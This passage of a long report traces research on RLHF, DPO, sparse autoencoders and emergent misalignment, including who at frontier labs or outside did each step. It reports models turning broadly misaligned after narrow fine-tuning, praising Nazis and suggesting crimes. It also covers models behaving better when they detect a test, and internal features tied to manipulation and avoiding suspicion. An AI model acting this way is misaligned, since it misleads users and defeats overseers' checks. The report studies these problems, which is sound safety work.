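Suppose the reward model gives answer a 2.0 and answer b 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the predicted chance that a person prefers a is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or 82 percent. If the person chooses a, the loss is −ln 0.82 = 0.20, and training widens the gap slightly. If the person chooses b, the loss is 1.70, and training pushes more than four times as strongly to narrow the gap. The prediction depends only on the gap, so rewards of 102 and 100.5 would give the same result.

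Suppose the starting model writes only a and b, equally often. Without a penalty, it would learn to write only a. With β set to 1, it does best by writing a 82 percent of the time and b 18 percent. The penalty then takes 0.49 from a's reward and adds 1.01 to b's, which leaves both with a full reward of about 1.51, so the model gains nothing by shifting further. Halving β would raise the share of a to 95 percent.

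The reward model has learned only from answers like those of the starting model, so its scores become unreliable for very different text. Without the penalty, the language model could learn to write strange answers that score well.

### From summaries to InstructGPT

RLHF took longer to apply to language models than to robots. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, recalls a prototype from mid-2017 that used a recurrent network and did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, now chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, then built a larger team at OpenAI that finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. The team had to build a lot of software for working with large models while OpenAI was still developing GPT-2.

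Outside OpenAI, a university group led by Florian Böhm also learned a reward from human feedback in 2019, using people's ratings of 2,500 news summaries. People preferred the summaries of a model trained on this reward to those of a model trained on a standard automatic score. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) cites Böhm's project and OpenAI's earlier one as the work closest to its own. It took the drift penalty from an earlier paper on dialogue.

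OpenAI's 2019 models had learned to copy sentences from the text because the hired labellers liked such summaries, though the researchers did not. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers closely and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to human-written ones 61 percent of the time. The figure was 43 percent for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. Some of the gain came from longer summaries, and adjusting for length lowered the feedback models' scores by about five points. The team released its 64,832 comparisons.

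Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to nearly anything a customer might ask of GPT-3, producing InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for some 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers to another 33,000 or so. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, so a single ranking could provide up to 36 comparisons. Most of the prompts came from customers testing earlier versions of the model.

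The table gives the share of cases in which labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to other versions of GPT-3 of the same size.

| InstructGPT compared with | Labellers who preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with examples in its prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned only on the contractors' answers | 73% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a public set of language tasks | 78% |
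| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0, another public set | 79% |

Labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3, and those who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. On tasks that required sticking to a given text, InstructGPT made things up in 21 percent of answers, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. But InstructGPT showed no less social bias than GPT-3, and it wrote more toxic text when a prompt asked for it.

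Training InstructGPT took less than 2 percent of the compute that OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3, so compute was not the main obstacle for outsiders. OpenAI had never released GPT-3's weights, and only OpenAI had its customers' prompts. Those prompts seem to have mattered because public task sets consisted largely of classification and question answering, which made up only about 18 percent of customers' use, while writing and brainstorming made up 57 percent.

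### When a model gives the feedback

Human labels are slow to collect, and each change in a company's aims may require new ones. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic replaced some of the human labelling with a model and 16 written principles.

Anthropic started with a model that it had trained only to be helpful, which would therefore answer dangerous requests. It prompted this model to criticize its own answer according to one of the principles and then rewrite it, and the model did this four times for each request. Anthropic fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. The new model then wrote pairs of answers to harmful requests, and another model chose the better answer in each pair according to a randomly drawn principle. One principle is to choose the answer that a wise and friendly person would be more likely to give. Anthropic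 trained a reward model on these choices and then followed the ordinary RLHF process.

People still made about 43 percent of the comparisons used to train the reward model. They made 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness, and a model made the other 182,831, which were about harm.

In tests with 52-billion-parameter models, crowdworkers found the new model less harmful than Anthropic's RLHF models at the same level of helpfulness, and it almost never gave evasive answers. The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage, because Anthropic told the testers to prefer answers that explained an objection, while the RLHF models had been trained on older data that tended to reward evasion. With too much training, the new model also became preachy and added stock reassurances to its answers.

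The method needs a model that can recognize harm, and Bai and colleagues found that larger models were much better at this. In 2022 few outsiders had a 52-billion-parameter model. The method could still help outsiders, because a company can publish a short list of principles, which readers can understand far more easily than tens of thousands of private labels.

### Removing the reward model

The last step of RLHF is the most difficult because the developer has to keep several large models in memory, generate new answers throughout training, and tune an algorithm, usually PPO, that is often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that a developer can skip the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They worked at Stanford, and one also had a post at the nonprofit research institute CZ Biohub.

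Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) relies on the fact that, with the drift penalty, the reward gap between two answers can be calculated from their probabilities before and after training. In the two-answer example, training moved a from 50 to 82 percent and b from 50 to 18 percent. The logarithms of those proportional changes are 0.49 and −1.01, which differ by 1.5, the same as the reward gap.

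The derivation for the general case has three steps:

1. With the penalty, the best possible model gives each answer the probability π = π₀ × e^(r/β) / Z. The number Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Calculating it would mean adding up every answer the model could possibly write, which is impractical.
2. Solving for the reward gives r = β × ln(π / π₀) + β × ln Z.
3. The probability that a person prefers a to b depends only on r(a) − r(b). Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and it cancels.

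This gives a loss that contains only the language model and its starting copy:

loss = −ln σ(β × ln(π(a) / π₀(a)) − β × ln(π(b) / π₀(b)))

Before training, the two copies are identical, so the formula predicts a 50 percent chance that a person prefers answer *a*. Training then raises the probability of the preferred answers and lowers that of the rejected ones, with the largest adjustments on the comparisons the model gets most wrong. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with making training simpler and more stable.

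Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO's. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 percent of the time. The evidence on dialogue was weaker because the public PPO model used for comparison did no better than the base model.

The summarization test used comparisons that OpenAI released in 2020, and the dialogue test used 170,000 conversations that Anthropic published. The Stanford team needed no company's help to derive the formula, but without those datasets it would have had to collect its own or settle for artificial tests.

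Meta used DPO to train the released Llama 3 assistants. Its Llama 3 paper reports that DPO took less compute than PPO for large models and gave better results, especially on following instructions. The Allen Institute for AI also used DPO on Tülu 3, before training it on problems with checkable answers, and in 2025 Meta included a light round of DPO in training Llama 4.

Post-training now combines human preferences with rewards for checkable answers, as in the last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the feedback used to train closed models still comes from people, or whether the developers use DPO.

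### Did alignment research speed up capabilities?

The people who developed RLHF at OpenAI did so for safety reasons. Christiano and colleagues hoped to reduce the risk of AI systems pursuing goals that differ from ours, Stiennon and colleagues cited long-term worries about misaligned AI, and OpenAI's Alignment team ran the InstructGPT project. But the method also made language models much easier to sell. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. A blog post from the time, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, recommended the paper even to readers who cared only about capabilities.

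A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argues that RLHF was a major capabilities advance. On this view, RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had an effect like $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The commenter adds that no other lab except Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI, had built its own RLHF system by then. That suggests the method might have arrived much later without the safety researchers.

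Christiano replies that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a chat assistant that anyone could easily use, and because the underlying model was much better than GPT-3. He argues that training on good example dialogues would have worked nearly as well, and that somebody would soon have tried RLHF anyway. He also argues that researchers need a basic method before they can study harder problems, such as supervising a model whose work people cannot judge. In his view, holding back RLHF would have hidden how capable models already were and made progress more abrupt when people found out.

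Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the model trained only on examples 73 percent of the time, so at least by their judgment, the results count against the claim about example dialogues. The commenter also cites Sydney, the erratic chatbot that Microsoft launched in Bing in early 2023, as a product made without RLHF. This is weak evidence because it depends on an outside observer's guess about how Microsoft trained Sydney.

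The two sides came closer once they agreed on what to measure. The commenter put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added 2 to 5 percent. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed very advanced AI by one to four weeks, while the commenter guessed eight to 16. Both estimates rest on little data and cover the whole effect of ChatGPT, not just the part due to RLHF.

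RLHF did little to add knowledge. It lowered GPT-3's scores on several public tests, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some ordinary pretraining into the process. RLHF improved how reliably the model used its abilities for the person asking, which supports classifying it as alignment research. If someone else would soon have invented it anyway, the early work deserves less blame for speeding up AI, but also less credit for making it safer.

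RLHF does not fully solve alignment. InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions, and a model trained to please human raters may learn to tell them what they want to hear, which is called sycophancy. Strauss and colleagues list sycophancy among the side effects that corporate alignment research overlooks. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a summary of a critical paper on the method, argues that companies should disclose more about how they use RLHF so that safety researchers and auditors can spot risks.

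### Who gets the credit

| Advance | First publication | Demonstration at scale | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a reward from comparisons | Outside researchers, by 2012 | OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017 | OpenAI, Anthropic and others |
| RLHF for summaries | OpenAI and a university group, 2019 | OpenAI, 2020 | None known |
| RLHF for general instructions | OpenAI, 2022 | OpenAI, 2022 | OpenAI and others |
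| Model feedback from written principles | Anthropic, 2022 | Anthropic, 2022 | Anthropic |
| DPO | Stanford, 2023 | Meta, 2024 | Meta, Allen Institute for AI |

Frontier labs ran every large-scale demonstration. Outsiders published two of the five advances first and share credit for another. The labs' lead on general instructions and model feedback came partly from having large models that nobody else could use, and open-weight models have since removed much of that advantage. An outside group can now download a strong model, use public comparisons or generate them with another model, and run DPO on rented chips. It still cannot see what millions of users ask a commercial chatbot, or which answers they like.

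## Sparse autoencoders for reading a model's internal features

Interpretability research, the largest topic among conference safety papers, tries to find out what happens inside a model as it writes. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that translates a model's internal numbers into features that people can recognize. Outside researchers and Anthropic published versions for language models within weeks of each other in autumn 2023. The frontier labs in this case are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba.

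### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

For each token, every layer of a language model produces lists of numbers called activations. Each neuron supplies one number in a list. If every neuron responded to only one kind of text, researchers could tell what a model was representing by checking which neurons were active.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in an image-recognition model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model they trained at Anthropic, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

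A likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as being in Korean) than it has neurons. Each feature has its own combination of neurons, and most neurons belong to several combinations. The overlap does little harm because most features are absent from any given text. Korean and DNA sequences, for example, seldom appear together, so they can share neurons.

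### Separating two features

Suppose a network has two neurons and two features, Korean text and academic citations. Each unit of the Korean feature adds 0.6 to neuron 1 and 0.8 to neuron 2. Each unit of the citation feature adds 1 to neuron 1 and nothing to neuron 2.

| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Korean, strength 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Citation, strength 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Both at once | 6 | 4 |

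Neuron 1 gives the same reading for Korean text and for a citation, but we can tell them apart by using both neurons. The strength of Korean is 1.25 times neuron 2's reading, and the strength of the citation is neuron 1's reading minus 0.75 times neuron 2's. In the last row, these formulas give 5 and 3.

In a real model nobody knows the combinations in advance, so a sparse autoencoder has to learn them from millions of activations. One half, the encoder, turns an activation x into a long list f of feature strengths, none of them negative. The other half, the decoder, multiplies each strength by that feature's combination of neurons and adds up the results to get a rebuilt activation, x̂. Training minimizes this loss:

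loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ|f|

The first part is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second part penalizes the total strength of the features, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

The penalty matters because a real model probably has more features than neurons, so many different lists can rebuild the same activation. Suppose the toy network has a third feature, computer code, which adds only to neuron 2. The reading (3, 4) could now mean Korean at strength 5, or a citation at strength 3 together with code at strength 4. Both rebuild the activation exactly, but the strengths add up to 5 for the first and 7 for the second, so the penalty favours Korean alone.

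The penalty also makes the answer slightly wrong. With λ set to 1, the loss is lowest when the strength of Korean is 4.5 instead of 5. The squared error is then 0.25 and the penalty is 4.5, so the loss is 4.75, compared with 5 for the exact answer.

### From the visual cortex to language models

Neuroscientists used this kind of mathematics long before anyone applied it to language models. In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed that the visual cortex might represent an image with a few active elements from a large set. In 2021 Olshausen, Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, applied sparse dictionary learning to a language model's activations. (Dictionary learning is the general name for finding a set of building blocks from which to reconstruct data.)

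Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gave researchers a reason to try this on a larger scale. It showed that superposition can arise during training when features are rare enough, and it suggested several remedies. One was to train models without superposition. Bricken and colleagues later tried this, but their models' neurons still responded to several things at once. Another was to use dictionary learning on an already trained model.

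Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, took up the second idea within months. Its interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, describes a test on artificial activations built from twice as many known features as dimensions. A simple autoencoder recovered nearly all of these features, which slightly surprised the researchers. The results on a small language model looked different, and the team could not tell whether it had found real features.

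Conjecture kept its code private, so outsiders had to rebuild the experiment from the written description. *Replication* did so and shared its own code. It also notes that Trenton Bricken, who had commented on Conjecture's draft, had replicated the result at Anthropic.

### Two papers in autumn 2023

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023. Bricken and colleagues followed on 4 October. The two groups used much the same method on different models.

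| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliations | EleutherAI, MATS, Bristol AI Safety Centre, Apollo Research | Anthropic |
| Main models | Pythia, with 70 and 410 million parameters | One-layer transformer with 512 neurons |
| Activations for training | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |

Cunningham and colleagues used a method from OpenAI to measure how easy the features were to interpret. GPT-4 read passages where a feature was active and wrote a description of it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict where the feature would be active in other passages, and the feature was scored on how well the predictions matched its actual activity. The features scored better than single neurons and those found by several standard data analysis methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one.

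The features also affected the model's output in sensible ways. One was active only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to write "s" next, as in "let's". The autoencoders still lost a lot of information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in the smaller Pythia model with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain its predictions are, rose from 25 to 40.

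Bricken and colleagues studied a much simpler model, but in far more detail. One team member rated features and neurons without knowing which were which, on a scale where scores above 8 meant quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for the features and 0 for the neurons. One feature, unlike any single neuron, responded mainly to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active.

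When Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with the output of their main autoencoder, which had 4,096 features, they kept 79 percent of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. An autoencoder with 131,072 features kept 94.5 percent. They warned against reading too much into these figures, because each further gain may take many more features.

The two groups published at nearly the same time because both were responding to Anthropic's 2022 paper and building on Conjecture's report. Sharkey had moved to Apollo Research and co-authored the outsiders' paper with Cunningham, while Bricken and colleagues described their autoencoder as similar to Sharkey's. They also cited the Cunningham paper and said that outside results on deeper networks made them more confident that their findings would generalize beyond one layer.

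Outside researchers have the better claim to publishing the sparse autoencoder first as a tool for language models, though Anthropic had already suggested the general approach, dictionary learning. Anthropic's paper made the more convincing case that the features were real, partly because the team had the resources to use at least 160 times as many activations.

### The move to large models

In 2024 the labs applied the method to their own products. Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Feedbagel's *Anthropic researchers extract interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet using sparse autoencoders* (2026). Some features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images. Others related to deception, sycophancy and power-seeking, and researchers could change the model's behaviour by adjusting them.

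OpenAI scaled the method to GPT-4 and replaced the penalty with TopK, a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each activation. Google DeepMind developed a version that learns a separate threshold for each feature. Both changes reduce the shrinkage in the toy example because the features that are kept are no longer penalized for their strength.

Google DeepMind made the most useful contribution for outsiders by releasing Gemma Scope, a set of trained autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. Researchers who downloaded them could skip the costly training and start studying features. Machine Herald (2026) reports that the company released a second version in December 2025. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) cites Qwen-Scope, a similar set from Alibaba's Qwen team for its Qwen3.5 models.

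Some people doubted that larger models had strengthened the case for sparse autoencoders. The 2024 blog post *EIS XIII* complained that Anthropic had presented cherry-picked examples and not shown that autoencoders could compete with other methods at diagnosing or fixing a model's problems.

### Do the features mean anything?

Nobody has a list of the true features in a real model, so researchers cannot directly check whether the features an autoencoder finds are correct. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, whose affiliations included LASR Labs, University College London and MATS, documented one kind of error in *A is for Absorption* (2024). As an autoencoder grows, a feature such as "math" tends to split into finer ones such as "algebra" and "geometry", and the general feature can then miss cases it should cover. For instance, an "animal" feature might not activate on the word "cat" because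 a "cat" feature activates instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is lower for one active feature than for two.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) returned to artificial data, whose true features they knew. They used 32 times as many features as dimensions, compared with Conjecture's two, which is closer to how researchers use the method in practice. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four designs they tested recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, although they explained about 71 percent of the variation in the data. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. All four mostly found the most common features and missed the rare ones, which is worrying for safety because signs of deception may be rare too.

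They also ran a test on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 in which they fixed part of each autoencoder at random values, or kept it close to them, and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, and did about as well on tests of prediction and editing. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) similarly found that autoencoders trained on a random language model got quality scores much like those for a trained model.

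Bricken and colleagues tried the random-model test in 2023 and reached a different conclusion. They found mostly features for single tokens, and could make little sense of the others. They inspected the features directly, while the later study compared standard scores. The most likely explanation is that good scores are too easy to get. That weakens many published claims of success, but it does not show that the features are meaningless.

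### Google DeepMind's negative results

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once named scaling sparse autoencoders as one of its two main goals. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on that team tested whether the autoencoders' features were more useful than simpler methods for detecting harmful requests, including ones hidden by jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

The simpler method was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the raw activations with weights learned from labelled examples. On the new jailbreaks, the probe scored above 0.999, where 1 means it ranked every harmful prompt above every harmless one. A single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. About 20 features together fit them but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap for single features.

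Autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that only the harmless examples contained questions. A detector could therefore have relied on question marks instead of harmful content. The team fixed the data, which probably helped the linear probe too.

Smith and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to transform interpretability, and moved most of their effort elsewhere. Their decision also rested on other groups' results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), for example, found no combination of autoencoders and simple methods that consistently beat the simple methods alone. By December, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, was arguing in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) for work that researchers can test against concrete safety goals.

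Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the test did not measure what the team said it did. He argued that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not help a detector generalize, because "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few of them. He blamed the poor result on the choice of task and said it was more evidence against interpretability in general than against autoencoders. The team replied that it had weighed many failures together, and that if autoencoders were so good, it should not be this hard to find tasks where they win.

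Another commenter pointed out that the comparison favours the probe. A probe learns from labelled examples of the thing it has to detect, while an autoencoder gets no labels and loses some information when it rebuilds the activation. Autoencoders may therefore be best used to find things that nobody has thought to label, as *Position* (2025) argues. Smith and colleagues accept much of this but still recommend autoencoders for investigating puzzling behaviour. They note that simpler methods sometimes find the same clues.

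Marks thinks the most important use of sparse autoencoders is to stop a model from relying on the wrong information when nobody has labelled data to separate it from the right information. For example, a classifier that guesses people's jobs from their biographies might rely partly on gender. A researcher could find the gender features and switch them off. Marks and co-authors did this, but a later test showed that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks concedes that the task was easier than it looked, but maintains that few other methods could handle a harder version.

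### Audits before release

Anthropic has continued to use features in safety work. Its 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* was the company's first to include evaluations with tools from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's calculations. Researchers gave the model emails designed to tempt it into blackmail and found that features related to artificial or test-like situations became active. When they suppressed these features, the model mentioned less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases it misbehaved more, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

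Results like this justify looking inside a model, because in ordinary tests a model can look safer than it is if it behaves better when it detects a test. This result is weaker evidence for sparse autoencoders in particular. Nanda argues that simple steering, which adds or subtracts a direction in the activations, worked better in that audit than more complex methods.

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*, from February 2026, lists autoencoder features among several experimental tools in its alignment assessment. The company later trained an autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview. According to the notes in *White-Box Interpretability*, the autoencoder's features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduces a method that describes activations in ordinary text, and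 acknowledges that trained researchers still have to interpret the output of sparse autoencoders.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies and traced many of the ongoing disagreements in the wider field to differences in tasks and comparison methods. In one test of controlling a model's output language, a direction taken from the raw activations scored 84.5 and one from an autoencoder scored 42.3. The two used different layers, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues also stress that changing a feature can change a model's behaviour without showing how the model normally produces it.

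Features can also be useful for capabilities research. *Follow the Features* (2026) uses them to guide instruction tuning, with the aim of getting good results from less data.

### Which steps needed a lab

| Step | Who | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Test on artificial data, 2022 | Conjecture | Modest compute |
| Features in open language models, 2023 | Outside researchers | Open weights and one GPU |
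| Detailed study of a one-layer model, 2023 | Anthropic | A small model and 8 billion activations |
| Features in Claude and GPT-4, 2024 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Private weights and large compute |
| Public autoencoders for Gemma, 2024 | Google DeepMind | Large compute |
| Tests of the method's flaws, 2024 to 2026 | Outsiders and Google DeepMind | Mostly open weights |
| Audits of new Claude models, 2025 and 2026 | Anthropic | Private weights |

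People with small grants could do the early work. Cunningham and colleagues could train an autoencoder in less than an hour on one GPU. For scoring, they relied on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 credits donated by OpenAI, but they needed only API access to those models. Studying the features themselves required a model with open weights, such as Pythia.

Open-weight models let outside researchers keep working on sparse autoencoders after 2023. Korznikov and colleagues trained their main autoencoders, which had 73,728 features for Gemma 2 and 131,072 for Llama 3, in about 12 hours each on one chip. That would cost about $24 per autoencoder at $2 an hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed for R1. Google DeepMind got its negative results on an open-weight Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, so an outside group could have run nearly the same experiment.

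Outsiders can test whether an autoencoder's features are reliable in Gemma or Llama, but only Anthropic can check whether a feature labelled "avoiding suspicion" in an audit of an unreleased Claude model tracks attempts to avoid suspicion.

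## Emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting

In February 2025 a team of outside researchers reported that training a chatbot to write insecure code could lead it to praise Nazis and suggest hiring a hitman. They called the effect emergent misalignment because the harmful behaviour appeared far outside the training task. OpenAI published a study of the causes four months later, and before the end of the year Anthropic was using a remedy, inoculation prompting, to train Claude. The frontier labs in this case are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Researchers used open models from the last two in several of the experiments.

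### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The project's leaders worked at Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Their co-authors came from the Center on Long-Term Risk (a London nonprofit), the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, and none listed a frontier lab as an employer. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) published a fuller account in *Nature* as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

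"Emergent Misalignment: Narrow finetuning can produce broadly misaligned LLMs" describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets anyone with an account on the computer change the copy. As expected, the trained model wrote insecure code on more than 80 percent of new coding tasks.

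Betley and colleagues asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had GPT-4o itself rate how harmful each answer was. Surprisingly, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 percent. The researchers acknowledge that, because they chose the questions, these figures don't measure how often such a model would misbehave with ordinary users.

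Three control experiments narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect. A model trained to stop refusing harmful requests complied with them but did not show the same broad misalignment. In the third control, the insecure answers stayed the same but the user asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a security class, and the model gave aligned answers to the unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues concluded that what matters is the intent the answers imply, since an assistant looks malicious when it secretly adds flaws to a stranger's code but not when it helps a teacher.

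The team also produced misalignment without training on code. They trained GPT-4o on 14,927 number sequences written by a model that had been instructed to be evil. The sequences often included numbers such as 666 and 911. The resulting model gave misaligned answers, mostly when the question had the same format as the training data.

### Outside research on a closed model

The team was from outside the frontier labs but relied on two of them. GPT-4o's weights are private, so the team could run its main experiment only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which trains a copy of the model on examples a customer uploads and then lets the customer send it questions. OpenAI also supplied computing credits through a programme for researchers. The coding tasks came from an earlier study of hidden misbehaviour in models, led by Anthropic researchers, who had published their data.

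The effect was weaker in open-weight models. Fewer than a tenth of the answers from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct were misaligned. But open weights let the researchers test the model every ten training steps, and they found that copies trained on secure and insecure code behaved much alike until about step 40 and then diverged. They could also fine-tune the purely pretrained version, which OpenAI does not offer for GPT-4o.

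Outside researchers could probably have discovered emergent misalignment without OpenAI's service, but later. A team that included two Google DeepMind researchers soon trained open models on bad medical, financial and sporting advice, and got misaligned answers 40 percent of the time from a model with only 14 billion parameters. But that team already knew what to look for. Someone who had only Qwen and the insecure code in early 2025 would have seen a much weaker effect and might have attributed it to poor training.

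This kind of access is now ending. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option in May 2026, and active customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. OpenAI can still make private arrangements, as it did for a 2026 follow-up by some of the same researchers, when it let them fine-tune without the usual safety filters. Researchers who need such an arrangement must first persuade the company, whereas in 2025 anyone with a payment card could fine-tune a model to test an unusual idea.

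### OpenAI looks inside the model

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, tested how general the effect was in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to each. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any area made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

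They also got the effect from reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers. This rules out the simple explanation that the model was copying the style of an evil text, because the reward is just a number, with no text to copy.

To find the cause, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations and compared the features before and after fine-tuning:

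1. They measured each feature's average activity on 44 test questions and kept the 1,000 features with promising increases.
2. They added each of these features to the original model's activations, to see whether it caused misalignment, and subtracted it in the misaligned models, to see whether it stopped it.
3. They kept the ten features with the strongest effects and read the texts that activated them most.

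The most powerful one, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, was active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreak prompts that tell a model to play a role. They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining. Bad advice is more likely to come from some characters than others, so training on it strengthens those characters and everything else they tend to say.

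The feature also worked as an early warning. It became noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, while misalignment did not appear in answers to the test questions until the bad share reached 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code. The damage seemed easy to repair, since fine-tuning the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code cut its misalignment score to 0.1 percent.

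Outsiders could not have done this study on GPT-4o, because it required the model's activations, a sample of its pretraining data and versions of the models without safety training. But they could do similar work on open models, and at about the same time another group found a single direction in the activations of small open models that controlled the effect.

### Rival explanations

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a different explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. If erosion were the only cause, models that never had safety training would not become misaligned, but in two studies they did. Betley and colleagues produced misalignment in a purely pretrained Qwen model, although they had to put the questions inside a coding template because the model answered everything with code. Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o without safety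 training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, and that a version of o3-mini without it became more misaligned than the ordinary one. Erosion may still contribute in some models.

Later work mostly supports the persona account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how to extract the persona from a model before any harmful training, which makes the persona harder to dismiss as a label researchers attach afterwards. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning predict how misaligned its answer is afterwards.

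*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about how robust the effect is. Its experiments reproduced emergent misalignment but showed that it depended on seemingly minor properties of the training data. A few good examples at first appeared to cure the models almost at once, but most of that effect came from a difference in answer length. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could push models back and forth between misaligned and aligned. OpenAI's 120-example cure may not have this flaw, but it would be worth repeating with answers of matched length.

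### Asking for the behaviour you don't want

The teaching control in the original study pointed to a possible remedy. If a model doesn't become malicious when the user has asked for insecure code, a developer whose training data contains unwanted behavior could add a request for that behavior to every example, then leave the request out when people use the model. Two groups published this idea in October 2025, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) worked mainly at the Center on Long-Term Risk. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) were mostly on fellowships, with advisers from Anthropic and Redwood Research. Daniel Tan suggested the name when the second group discovered that both groups were testing the same idea.

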